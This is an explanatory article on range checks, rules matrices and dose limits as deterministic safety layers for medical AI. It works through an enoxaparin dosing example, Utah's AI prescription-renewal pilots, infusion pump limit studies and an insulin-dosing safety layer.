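# Range checks and pre-verified rules matrices for safety-critical AI outputs in medicine

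## What range checks and rules matrices do in a medical AI system

Range checks and rules matrices are ordinary program code that sits between a medical AI model and the people or machines that would act on its output. A range check tests whether a number, such as a dose, lies between a minimum and a maximum. A rules matrix is a decision table that assigns an allowed action to each combination of conditions. For example, it might allow one injection a day for a patient with failing kidneys and no bleeding. Together with the code that supplies their inputs and acts on their results, they make up a checking layer. Some authors use "guardrail" or "verification layer" for much the same thing.

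Medical AI systems need checks because a large language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text) can write a wrong dose in the same confident prose as a right one. *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (Hakim, Painter and colleagues, 2024) calls the errors that matter most here "never events", a hospital safety term for events that are harmful, wholly preventable and therefore unacceptable. Examples include dosing errors and a severe reaction to a drug that the patient should never have received. A model that gets the dose right in 99 cases out of 100 does not meet that standard. A checking layer stops particular outputs that nobody should act on, without changing the model.

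### One patient, one dose

A hypothetical 80-year-old woman weighs 60 kg and has a serum creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL. (Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys remove, so a high level suggests they are working poorly.) She is in hospital with a clot in a deep vein and is due to receive enoxaparin, an injected anticoagulant, alongside warfarin. A language model reads her record and proposes 60 mg of enoxaparin every 12 hours.

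The US enoxaparin label from Sanofi-Aventis (2026) gives the standard hospital treatment for such a clot as 1 mg per kg of body weight every 12 hours, or 1.5 mg per kg once a day. The proposed 60 mg is exactly 1 mg per kg, so it looks fine by that standard. But the label lists a different dose, in a separate table, for patients with severe kidney impairment (a creatinine clearance below 30 mL/min), who get 1 mg per kg once a day.

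Creatinine clearance is the volume of blood plasma that the kidneys clear of creatinine each minute. Measuring it takes a timed urine collection, so clinicians and software usually estimate it with the Cockcroft-Gault formula of 1976. In the notation of MSD Manuals' *Creatinine Clearance Estimate by Cockcroft-Gault Equation*, slightly rearranged, with age in years, weight in kg and creatinine in mg/dL:

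creatinine clearance = (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine), times 0.85 for women

For this patient, the formula gives (140 − 80) × 60 / (72 × 1.5) = 33.3, which the factor for women reduces to 28.3 mL/min. That is below 30, so the row for severe kidney impairment applies and her dose is 60 mg once a day. The model's proposal would double her daily dose of a drug that her body eliminates slowly and whose main danger is bleeding.

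### Limits, the matrix and what "pre-verified" means

A range check on the size of the injection would not catch this. If the hospital pharmacy sets the limits for one injection at 30 mg and 150 mg, the smallest and largest prefilled syringes on the label, the proposed 60 mg passes. The check is still worth having because it stops errors like 600 mg, which an extra zero would produce.

A limit can be hard, meaning the user cannot override it, or soft, meaning it triggers a warning that the user can override. Dose limits of both kinds are older than medical AI. Hospitals load them into the drug libraries of infusion pumps, as *TJC Offers Tips to Boost Smart Infusion Pump Safety* describes, and electronic ordering systems also check doses. *Systemic Defenses to Prevent Intravenous Medication Errors in Hospitals* (Kuitunen, Niittynen and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the evidence on both technologies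 from 2005 to 2016. Hakim and colleagues use the terms differently, calling a check "hard" if it returns a yes-or-no result and "soft" if it returns a probability.

What catches the error in the patient's case is the rules matrix, because it takes her kidneys into account. A much simplified fragment for the hospital treatment of deep vein clots could look like this:

| Contraindication | Creatinine clearance | Allowed action |
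|---|---|---|
| Yes | Any value, or unknown | Block enoxaparin |
| No | Below 30 mL/min | 1 mg/kg once a day |
| No | 30 mL/min or above | 1 mg/kg every 12 hours, or 1.5 mg/kg once a day |
| No | Unknown | Refer to a person |
| Unknown | Any value, or unknown | Refer to a person |

"Contraindication" here means any of those listed on the label: active major bleeding, a known hypersensitivity to enoxaparin, heparin or pork products, or a history of heparin-induced thrombocytopenia (an immune reaction to heparin that lowers the platelet count) within the past 100 days or with antibodies still in the blood. A real matrix would have a separate column for each of these, plus columns for the reason for treatment and the patient's other drugs.

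A matrix is pre-verified if someone has proved before use that it has certain stated properties for every possible input. One property worth proving here is that no combination with a clearance below 30 leads to a twice-daily dose. The two condition columns can each take three values, so a pharmacist can check all nine combinations by hand. Twenty yes-or-no conditions make more than a million combinations, and a proof of that size needs software. Unlike ordinary testing, which tries only some combinations, a proof covers all of them. However, it covers only the properties that someone thought to state, and it assumes the input values are correct.

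### The path of one proposal

Before any rule can run, software has to turn the patient's record and the model's text into typed values with units and codes, a step called input structuring. This is fairly easy for the model's text, because a developer can make the model fill in fixed fields (drug, amount, unit, interval) and choose from listed values. The patient's record is harder to structure, because her weight may be in a database field while a bleed last week may appear only in a nurse's note.

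The range check comes next. It passes the proposal because 60 mg is within the limits of 30 to 150 mg. The code then computes a clearance of 28.3 mL/min, finds that she has no contraindication, and looks up the row for that combination. The row allows 60 mg once a day, but the model proposed 60 mg every 12 hours, so the layer blocks the proposal. It would have released a proposal of 60 mg once a day. If nobody had recorded her weight, the code could not have computed her clearance, and the case would have gone to a person.

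*Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026), a study of questions about over-the-counter medicines, uses a similar checker. It uses word lists and text patterns to extract the medicine, the dose and the times from a question, then looks up dosing rules taken from official drug labels. It tests whether enough time has passed since the last dose and whether the next one would push the 24-hour total over the maximum. The checker returns "yes", "no", "ambiguous" if a needed fact is missing, "unparsed" if the extraction failed, or "out of scope" if no rule matches the medicine. An ambiguous result calls for asking the user, an unparsed one for fixing the extraction, and an out-of-scope one for writing a new rule. A checker limited to "yes" and "no" would have to report all three cases as one or the other, and reporting them as "yes" could have serious consequences.

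Designers differ on what should follow a block. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) describes a prescribing agent for traditional Chinese medicine whose checking layer combines dose ceilings for 15 toxic herbs with tables of herbs that a prescriber must not combine or must not give in pregnancy. When a prescription breaks a rule, the system makes the model write a new one rather than silently correcting the old one. It also flags every patient over 70 for human review, so a person would review the case of the woman in the example whatever the tables contained. In *The Missing Layer*, Kumar and Jha (2026) sketch a clinical dosing adviser in which a contraindication blocks the recommendation and puts the case in a high-severity queue. Their wider design also logs each decision with the version of the rules behind it, so that a reviewer can later find the clause responsible. The adviser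 is an illustration, and they report no measurements for it.

### Deterministic checks, classifiers and models as judges

The checks described so far are deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same result. Anyone can trace a result to the rule that produced it. Developers also use two kinds of learned check.

A safety classifier is a smaller model, trained on examples, that scores each output. Someone then picks the score above which the system intervenes. Hakim and colleagues built a similar tool for reports of drug side effects. Their software turns each incoming document into a list of numbers and measures how far it lies from the reports in the training data. It discards documents that lie too far away or sends them to a reviewer. Moving the threshold trades missed cases against false alarms. A frozen classifier may well be as repeatable as a rules matrix, but its boundary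 isn't written down, so people can't read it, dispute it or compare it with a drug label, and retraining can move it unnoticed.

The other learned check is a second language model that acts as a judge, usually with written instructions. The instructions in *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) define a dose statement as a quantity with a medical unit, a frequency, or an instruction to change a dose. They also grade orders to the patient by severity. Telling someone to take an ordinary antihistamine scores 2, while telling them to change the dose of an existing prescription scores 4. The borderline sentence "You should take a higher dose of your medication" scores 2 or 3, depending on whether the medicine needs a prescription. A judge is the better tool for that sentence because it contains no number for a range check to test. However, a judge may grade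 the same sentence differently on another day. Lowering the randomness of its output reduces this variation but does not guarantee that it will apply its instructions consistently.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety in the Healthcare Sector* (2026) describes rules as fast, cheap and transparent but inflexible, and a judging model as flexible but slower and more expensive. It also lists a hybrid, in which rules make a first pass and a model assesses the unclear cases. The guide excludes software that counts as a medical device, such as treatment decision support, so it would probably not cover the enoxaparin adviser. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (2026) reverses this order in a system that reviews clinical trial reports. The language model may suggest items to look at, but only deterministic code or a human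 reviewer may find that something is wrong. For a dose that can cause a fatal bleed, the second arrangement seems safer because the model's judgement is never final.

Deterministic checks test only the conditions that someone wrote down. Hakim and colleagues concede that their drug-name check, which compares names in the source with names in the translation, misses slightly misspelled ones because the dictionary does not contain them. *Medi-Gemma* (2026) has a safety layer that searches the model's text for listed disease terms and applies the highest risk tier it finds. Without a rule for negation, such a search would presumably flag a note that rules the disease out. The enoxaparin fragment above has no column for spinal procedures, so it would release 60 mg tonight even if the patient were due to have a spinal catheter placed tomorrow morning. The label warns of bleeding around the spinal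 cord and lasting paralysis, and advises waiting at least 24 hours after a treatment dose before placing a catheter, with longer delays to consider when kidney function is this poor.

### Where a correct-looking verdict can still be wrong

Anyone who builds or judges a checking layer therefore has to ask whether the rules are right, whether the software applies them correctly, and whether the inputs are accurate.

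The formula in the example is also a human-written rule, and people dispute it. According to the National Kidney Foundation's *Cockcroft-Gault Equation for Estimating Creatinine Clearance*, it rests on data from 249 white men, and the 15% reduction for women was an estimate. The foundation now wants clinicians to base drug doses on newer equations for kidney filtration, but the enoxaparin label still gives its threshold in creatinine clearance. Sources also differ on which weight to use. MSD Manuals specify lean body weight, while the MDCalc calculator switches between actual, ideal and adjusted weight according to body mass index. For many patients, these differences would not change the dose. The patient in the example is so close to the threshold that a weight of 64 kg, or a creatinine of 1.4 instead of 1.5, would move her creatinine clearance above 30 and put her in the twice-daily row.

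Programmers can also implement correct rules incorrectly. If a programmer forgets the factor for women, the code calculates the patient's clearance as 33.3 and the layer approves the twice-daily dose. A proof about the matrix alone would not reveal the mistake, because the matrix returns the correct row for 33.3.

False inputs do the same damage even when the software has no bugs. The formula assumes a stable creatinine level, so a result from last week is misleading if her kidneys have failed since. If someone enters her weight as 132, in pounds, and the software reads it as kilograms, it calculates her clearance as 62 mL/min. Often the fact is not in a form that the rules can read. In *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026), a rule-based system found none of the true risks in the category that covers patients such as the frail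 elderly and people with kidney impairment, because clinicians usually record such things in notes and laboratory reports rather than database fields. The paper's own method, which infers these facts from the text, found most of these risks. Across all categories it caught 95% of the risks, but about one in five of its warnings was wrong. A checking layer that gets its facts this way again depends on a language model, before any of the rules are applied.

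## Dividing the work between the model and the rules

Developers can partly control how much a checking layer depends on a language model. They can have the model collect inputs and use rules to determine the action, or have the model propose an action and use rules to check it, as in the enoxaparin example. They can also restrict the system to a list of drugs or tasks and refer everything else to a clinician. Real systems often combine these arrangements, but each has different failure modes.

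### The rules choose the action

For the 80-year-old woman, a system of this kind would use the model only to find her age, sex, weight, creatinine and contraindications. The matrix would then return 60 mg once a day. The model could still report the wrong weight, but it could not supply a made-up dose, because the system would take the dose only from the matrix.

A matrix that chooses a dose has to be more complete than one that only checks it. If the woman's creatinine clearance were 40 mL/min, the enoxaparin matrix would allow two regimens, which is enough to judge a proposal. Choosing between them would take another rule or a person. So having the matrix choose works best where clinicians already follow a written protocol.

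People with type 2 diabetes often need many small changes to their dose of long-acting insulin, but doctors typically make them at clinic visits three to six months apart. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) tested a voice assistant that made the changes at home. The AI handled the conversation, and deterministic rules set the dose. A clinician first chose the starting dose, the target range for fasting glucose and the instructions for changing the dose. Each day the patient told an Amazon smart speaker about their recent insulin use and glucose readings, and the software applied the clinician's instructions and gave an updated dose. The rules followed the algorithms of two endocrinology associations and included emergency steps for very low or very high glucose.

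The trial ran at four Stanford primary care clinics in 2021 and 2022 and followed 32 adults for eight weeks, 16 with the assistant and 16 with usual care. The median time to the optimal dose was 15 days with the assistant, while fewer than half of the usual-care group reached it in 56 days. Thirteen of the 16 patients with the assistant reached good glucose control, compared with 4 of the 16 in usual care. The assistant made an average of 7.3 dose changes per patient and the clinicians made 1.6, which probably explains much of the difference. Patients had 11 episodes of mild low blood sugar with the assistant and 10 with usual care, and nobody had a severe episode.

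These are good results from a very small trial. Most of the data came from the patients' own reports, and average glucose in the usual-care group rose during the trial, which may exaggerate the benefit. The trial didn't compare the app with another running similar rules, so it can't show what the voice interface added. It is also weak evidence on rare harms. Even if one patient in six would have a severe low, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in a group of 16.

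The team built the software in 2020 and early 2021, so the technology is now dated. A developer today could replace the voice software with a language model and leave the rules unchanged, so that the language model would not control the insulin.

Researchers have also tested software that adapts its insulin doses to the patient. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a systematic review of randomised trials, describes a trial of such software by Unsworth and colleagues in type 1 diabetes. The analysis covered 33 people, who used an adaptive dose calculator and a non-adaptive one for 12 weeks each. The adaptive calculator did no better at keeping daytime glucose in range, and patients accepted 78.7% of its meal-dose recommendations, compared with 93.5% for the non-adaptive one. One small trial is not conclusive,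 but it gives no reason to abandon fixed rules for this task.

### The model proposes and the rules check

Many medical decisions have no complete protocol. A model can read a long record and suggest a treatment for a combination of illnesses that no table covers, while the rules enforce the few boundaries that people have agreed on. These rules can be much shorter than a complete protocol, and they keep working when the developer replaces the model.

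The drawback is that the rules release any proposal they allow, even a poor one. If the matrix allows two enoxaparin regimens, the patient gets the one the model picked, even if it was picked for a bad reason.

Safety also depends on how the system handles a proposal that no rule mentions. The enoxaparin matrix lists permitted actions and blocks everything else. The wound-care system *Medi-Gemma* also has a filter that searches the model's text for banned phrases, such as unauthorised dosage instructions, and replaces the text with a safety alert if it finds one. Such a filter tends to miss dangerous instructions worded in ways that nobody listed. Lists of permitted actions tend to block some proposals unnecessarily, but for a drug that can cause a fatal bleed, that is better than letting a dangerous one through.

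### A list of permitted drugs: the Utah pilots

The third arrangement, which Utah is testing on prescription renewals, limits what the system may handle. State and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah officials waived those requirements and the federal drug regulator has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

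The first pilot is with Doctronic. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out its terms. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025 for 12 months, with one possible extension. The system may renew prescriptions for 192 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start or change a treatment.

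A patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle. The system then looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed drugs, and refers the case to a clinician if the dose or schedule has changed. Next, the AI asks about the reason for the drug, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness, and decides whether to renew the prescription. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

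The list excludes injected drugs such as enoxaparin, so the woman's prescription would go to a clinician. This is a sensible result, and it requires no rule about kidneys. But her doctor might later switch her to apixaban, an anticoagulant tablet that is on the list. In effect, the list is a rules matrix whose only column is the drug's name, so it gives the same result for her as for a 50-year-old with healthy kidneys. Any check of her age, kidney function or other details depends on the AI's questions.

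The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) points out that a dispensing record does not reliably include recent creatinine results or a new diagnosis of kidney disease, and that this information matters most for long-term treatment, which is what the pilot covers. The office considered requiring access to the patient's health record, or a free video appointment, for renewal, but decided against it, partly because 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and might lose access. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records and record why any patients refuse.

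One of its reasons was that the list already leaves out the drugs for which a full record would matter most. The memo's own proposals for anticoagulants are hard to reconcile with that. It proposes that before each renewal of apixaban or rivaroxaban, the system should ask about bleeding, signs of a brain haemorrhage, new painkillers and planned procedures, and send any "yes" to a physician. Current laboratory values should also be on file, and a physician should reassess kidney function at about 90 days. These checks would add columns to the matrix, which seems to imply that the name of the drug is not enough.

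Utah's second pilot, with the psychiatric clinic Legion Health, is narrower. It covers maintenance drugs such as common antidepressants and excludes controlled substances, benzodiazepines and antipsychotics. Patients must be stable, have a treatment plan with a psychiatrist and have had no psychiatric hospital stay in the past year, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. The system must hand over to a clinician if it detects suicidality, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires physician agreement with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions, or at most four disagreements, and with more than 99% of the next 1,000.

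### Which of Utah's conditions are in code

It matters whether ordinary code enforces these conditions or the AI is supposed to follow them. The public documents rarely specify which. The table compares what code would need to test each condition with how the documents describe it.

| Condition | What code would need | How the documents describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic: the drug is on the list | The correct drug name | A duty in the contract |
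| Doctronic: no controlled substances | The correct drug name | "Hard stops" |
| Doctronic: the prescription is up to date | Two prescriptions in structured form | Referral if they differ |
| Doctronic: no worrying change in health | A judgement about the conversation | Referral above "predetermined safety thresholds", with no values given |
| Legion: no suicidality, mania or severe side effects | A judgement about the conversation | "Hard stops" when the AI detects them |

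The restriction on controlled substances is the one most likely to be enforced in code, though the state does not explain the mechanism even there. The term "hard stop" means less for Legion. Code can require a referral once the system has recorded suicidality, but recognising it in what the patient writes probably falls to a language model. If the model misses it, the stop is not triggered. Anyone judging such a pilot should therefore ask where the test for each condition runs and what supplies its input.

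### How the pilots stand

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit yet. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reports that a physician still had to approve every renewal in October 2026. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the state has kept the program but dropped two drugs from the list.

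Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Origo adds that physicians thought the caution was justified in 69% of the cases the system held back and excessive in 31%. So out of 100 requests, physicians would have objected to six or seven renewals and judged that about nine requests were held back unnecessarily.

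An agreement rate of 91% would fail Legion's 98% test. Doctronic's agreement calls for benchmarks on the same measure but sets no pass mark. Disagreements don't necessarily cause harm, though, and Doctronic rated the ones it reported as posing anywhere from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the sample was small. The state has started an independent review, which should carry more weight.

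Doctronic argues in its proposal to the state that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient or by asking a standard set of questions. Delays also do harm, because patients run out of medicine. The memo makes a similar comparison with pharmacists, who can already give emergency refills in most states based on dispensing history alone, but it concedes that a pharmacist may know the patient and can talk to them face to face.

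The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in a letter that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing and Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. The American College of Physicians objected in a joint letter, on more technical grounds, that a system's agreement with physicians does not by itself show that it is safe to work alone. A renewal request can also give someone a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

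The point about agreement rates seems right. If the system made a dangerous mistake with one patient in 500, there would be about a 60% chance of seeing no such mistake in the first 250 patients. Physicians working from the same incomplete record as the AI may also agree with it and be wrong.

Utah also lets AI write new prescriptions for some lower-risk drugs, which neither renewal pilot allows. Nolla Health began doing this in October 2026, but only for eight acne medicines applied to the skin. A physician checks the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance. The state is also bringing in third-party evaluators, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

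### Prohibitions in a prompt and in code

A developer can instruct a model not to give doses for children in its prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. The instruction makes a forbidden answer less likely but not impossible, because the model also reads the user's text and the rest of the conversation, which can outweigh the instruction. A check in code runs outside the model, so if the code that sends orders to the pharmacy rejects an order, the order does not go out, whatever the model wrote.

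The two kinds of control are easy to confuse within one system. In *Medi-Gemma*, code looks up the patient's most recent visit, inserts it into the prompt, and instructs the model to treat that date as current. The lookup is deterministic, but the model may not follow the instruction. To enforce it, the code would also have to compare the date in the answer with the date in the record.

Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, put the prohibition in code from the start. Aletheia is an offline diagnostic assistant for clinics in sub-Saharan Africa that runs a small language model on an ordinary laptop. Its developers expected the model to answer a question about the gentamicin dose for a 3 kg newborn whatever its instructions were, possibly with a wrong number. So a screening program reads the clinician's text before the system searches its saved cases or builds a prompt. The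 program refuses dosing questions, prescription requests and questions about lethal doses, so the model never receives them and the system can't return a saved answer to them.

The screen refuses only when the text contains both a sign of a request and a sign of a hazard. Refusing on a hazard word alone would block ordinary history, such as a note that a patient received 500 mg of ceftriaxone that morning. On 21 test questions that the developers had held back, the screen made no mistakes, refusing 9 and passing 12. But with only nine questions to refuse, a screen that misses a quarter of dangerous questions would still catch all nine about 8% of the time. The screen also recognises words rather than meanings, so a dangerous question with unusual phrasing or a spelling mistake could get past it.

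Writing the screen in code guarantees that replacing the model won't change what it refuses, but whether it refuses the right questions still depends on its list of words. Users may also try to manipulate the model, which is another reason not to rely on it alone. An outside security test of Doctronic's system found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse.

### Which decisions to give to the rules

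Rules work best for decisions that depend on a few inputs someone can state exactly. The enoxaparin dose, for example, depends on the patient's weight, an estimate of kidney function and a short list of contraindications. Rules are less suited to deciding whether a patient with depression is stable enough for another 90 days of tablets. A developer could reduce that decision to a questionnaire score, but the score would leave out much of what a psychiatrist would notice.

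Clinicians also have to agree on the thresholds. The enoxaparin label gives a number for kidney function that a programmer can copy into a table, but "clinical complexity" has no such number. If the developer invents one, it may be wrong even though the code applies it consistently.

The effort is most worthwhile where a mistake could do severe harm. Nolla's chief executive argues that the likely side effects of acne creams are redness, dryness and peeling, and for drugs like these a review after the fact may be enough. That review would come too late if a mistake caused a patient to bleed the same day.

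Finally, the system needs a safe fallback for when the rules block an output, because blocking alone is not always safe. A patient who can't renew a blood pressure drug may stop taking it, and the woman with the clot needs an anticoagulant even if the proposed dose is wrong. In her case, the system has to alert a pharmacist or doctor before the next injection is due. If nobody is available to respond, the hospital should have a clinician set the dose from the start.

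When a decision fails these tests but the possible harm is severe, rules can still settle the smaller question of whether the system may handle the case at all. For example, Utah's policy office recommended taking flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, off Doctronic's original list rather than trying to write rules for renewing it safely. Excluding the drug requires checking only its name.

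## Setting the limits for a numerical output

If a system may propose doses, someone has to choose the limits to check them against. The enoxaparin example is a good test of each choice because the woman's correct dose, 60 mg once a day, is close to several wrong ones.

### Limits on one dose and on a whole day

An absolute limit, such as the pharmacy's hard limit of 150 mg per injection, is the same for every patient. It doesn't use patient data, so an error in a patient's record can't weaken it. However, it has to be high enough for large patients. At 1 mg per kg, the 150 mg limit would let a 60 kg woman receive two and a half times her correct dose, and it would still block the correct dose for a 160 kg patient.

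A limit per kilogram adjusts for the patient's weight. At 1 mg per kg, the woman's limit is 60 mg, which stops a dose of 120 mg as well as one of 600 mg. But the limit now depends on the recorded weight, so if the software reads her 132 pounds as kilograms, her limit rises to 132 mg. A model working from the same record would probably propose 132 mg, which passes both limits.

Neither limit stops the model's original proposal of 60 mg every 12 hours, because each injection is the right size. Stopping it requires a cumulative limit, where the software adds the proposed dose to everything she has received in the past 24 hours and compares the total with a maximum. Her maximum is 60 mg, and a second injection would bring the total to 120 mg.

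| Proposal | At most 150 mg per dose | At most 1 mg/kg per dose (60 mg) | At most 1 mg/kg per day (60 mg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 mg once a day | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| 120 mg once a day | Passes | Blocked | Blocked |
| 60 mg every 12 hours | Passes | Passes | Blocked |
| 60 mg once a day | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 30 mg once a day | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The last row is also an error, because half the correct dose may not control the clot. An upper limit can't catch an underdose, and the pharmacy's absolute minimum of 30 mg doesn't catch this one, so the layer also needs a minimum per kilogram.

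A daily limit takes more care to program than a limit on one dose. A total that restarts at midnight would allow 60 mg at 11 pm and another 60 mg at 1 am. A rolling 24-hour window prevents that, but it blocks the next day's dose if the nurse tries to give it half an hour early. For a once-daily drug, a window of about 22 hours would allow the early dose and still block a twice-daily schedule. The total also has to include doses given elsewhere, such as an injection in the emergency department before the patient reached the ward.

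### Limits on change, and limits that depend on another measurement

A rate-of-change limit compares a new value with the previous one. It is most useful for drugs with a wide normal range. For example, raising an infusion from 0.03 to 0.3 mL per hour is suspicious because it is a tenfold jump, even though both rates may be normal for some patients.

A limit on how much a dose can change can't test the first dose, because there is no earlier dose to compare it with. It also misses slow drift, because ten increases of 20% each multiply a dose by about six. And it can block a necessary change when a patient's condition changes suddenly. If the woman had been on the twice-daily schedule and her kidneys then failed, her daily dose should be halved, but a limit on changes in either direction might prevent that. For enoxaparin, it would therefore make sense to limit only increases.

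The last kind of limit depends on another measurement. For example, the woman's daily limit of 60 mg applies only to patients whose creatinine clearance is below 30 mL/min. The standard schedule comes to 120 mg a day at her weight, so a daily limit that didn't account for kidney function would have to allow that much, and the model's proposal would pass.

Such limits catch doses that would be safe for most people but not for this patient. However, they can fail when the measurement is wrong. For example, forgetting the factor for women would double her daily limit.

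### Soft limits, hard limits and the cost of narrow ones

A hard limit suits a dose that nobody should ever receive, and a soft limit suits one that is unusual but sometimes right. It can be difficult to tell from the number alone which kind of dose it is. Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units*, studied a year of infusion pump records from a hospital in Bogotá. The hard limit for noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, was 0.8 micrograms per kg per minute, and staff tried to program rates from 0.9 to 280. The highest rate, 350 times the limit, was almost certainly a slip, but the lowest might have been either a slip or a deliberate choice for a patient in severe shock.

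One solution is to set a soft limit at 0.8 and a hard limit several times higher. Staff could then confirm a rate of 0.9 but not one of 280. But a nurse who dismissed the warning could also give a rate of 1.6 by mistake.

The pumps recorded 5,589 hard-limit blocks across 35,738 infusions. Narváez-Martínez and colleagues treat blocks as prevented harm. This probably overstates the benefit, because one person may try the same rate several times and some of the blocked rates may have been appropriate. More seriously, staff ran 34% of the infusions in a basic mode that doesn't identify the drug, so the pump had no drug limits to apply. Staff couldn't override a hard limit, but they could avoid it by using this mode. A developer who puts hard limits around an AI system should check whether an order can reach the patient without passing through them.

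Narrow limits catch smaller errors, but they also cause more unnecessary blocks. With a hard limit of exactly 1 mg per kg, a 58 kg patient couldn't receive 60 mg, although rounding up by 2 mg is harmless. The patient would have to wait while someone resolved the order. A soft limit would allow the dose with a warning, but staff who see many pointless warnings tend to override all of them. Limits therefore need some allowance for rounding, though a larger allowance lets larger errors through.

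### Testing limits before use in a neonatal unit

*Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* (Kuitunen, Kärkkäinen and colleagues, 2022) first examines past errors at a newborn intensive care unit in Helsinki, before the unit's pump limits went live. Of the unit's 601 medication error reports from 2018 and 2019, 21 involved a wrong infusion rate, and 11 of those contained enough detail to show what had gone wrong. Six of these 11 were decimal errors, five of which led to ten times the intended rate. In two others, someone gave one drug at the rate meant for another.

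The team then set a soft upper limit for each of four drugs by multiplying the highest usual dose by 1.1, which leaves 10% for rounding. For fentanyl, an opioid, the highest usual dose was 2 micrograms per kg per hour, so the limit was 2.2. They chose soft limits because intensive care patients occasionally need more than the usual maximum. The same method would raise the woman's enoxaparin limit from 60 mg to 66 mg per dose.

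Two researchers programmed the pumps for imaginary babies of 1 kg and 3.5 kg, using 226 test cases.

| Test | Cases | Raised an alert | Raised no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual dose | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| 10 times the usual dose | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| 5 times the usual dose | 32 | 26 | 6 |
| 2 times the usual dose | 32 | 12 | 20 |
| Another drug's rate | 98 | 24 | 74 |

The limits caused no false alarms and caught every tenfold error, which is a good result. The errors they missed follow from simple arithmetic. If the correct dose is d, the highest usual dose is H and the error multiplies the dose by k, the pump raises an alert only when

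k × d > 1.1 × H, or equivalently k > 1.1 × H / d

Dopamine, which supports blood pressure, had a highest usual dose of 15 micrograms per kg per minute. If a baby should get 2, only an overdose of more than 8.25 times that amount raises an alert, so a fivefold overdose raises no alert. The heparin flush had a narrower range, from 0.36 to 0.6 units per hour, so even doubling the lowest dose raised an alert. In general, the wider a drug's normal range, the less an upper limit protects patients who need doses at the bottom of it.

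The formula also shows that the perfect score for tenfold errors depends on the doses the team tested. In one of the real incidents, a noradrenaline infusion ran at 0.3 mL per hour instead of 0.03. For a 1 kg baby on the concentration used in the tests, the limit was 0.82 mL per hour, so the same mistake would have raised no alert. The lowest noradrenaline rate in the tests for that baby was 0.15 mL per hour, five times the intended rate in the incident.

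Catching some of the missed errors requires a limit that depends on another measurement. The usual maximum for fentanyl was 1 for babies born before 37 weeks and 2 for the rest, but the limit of 2.2 applied to both groups. A premature baby could get twice the usual maximum without an alert. A separate limit for premature babies would fix this. It would help much less with mix-ups between drugs, because another drug's rate is often within the fentanyl limit. For the 1 kg baby, noradrenaline's lowest rate of 0.15 mL per hour is well below the fentanyl limit of 0.44.

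The test covered only a few drugs and had no lower limits, so it could not have caught the one reported decimal error that gave a tenth of the intended rate. It also counted alerts, and a nurse can override a soft alert. Even so, the method takes little effort and would work just as well for an AI system. A developer can multiply correct doses by 2, 5 and 10, divide them by the same numbers, swap drugs, and see which errors the limits miss before any patient is involved.

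### Limits on insulin

Insulin is harder to limit than enoxaparin because the safe amount changes from minute to minute. A pump gives people with type 1 diabetes a slow background supply, called basal insulin, and larger doses, called boluses, for meals or high glucose. A bolus keeps working for hours, and the insulin still acting from earlier doses is called insulin on board. If software ignores it, several reasonable boluses can add up to a dangerous dose.

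Sarkar (2026), in *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control*, describes a design called LLM-T1D that deals with this. Sarkar first trained a conventional controller by reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns from rewards and penalties, and then trained two small language models to imitate it. Every five minutes, the system gets a glucose reading from a sensor under the skin. The language model reads the recent glucose values, their trend and the insulin on board, and proposes a dose with an explanation. It cannot operate the pump. Its proposal goes to a deterministic safety layer, which works in three steps:

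1. It estimates the insulin on board, assuming that each past dose fades exponentially.
2. It cuts the proposed bolus if the total would exceed a maximum for that patient.
3. It cancels the bolus entirely if glucose is already low and falling quickly, for example below 100 mg/dL and dropping by more than 2 mg/dL per minute. Basal insulin continues.

If a patient's maximum is 5 units and 2 units are still acting, the layer delivers 3 units whether the model proposes 4.5 or 50.

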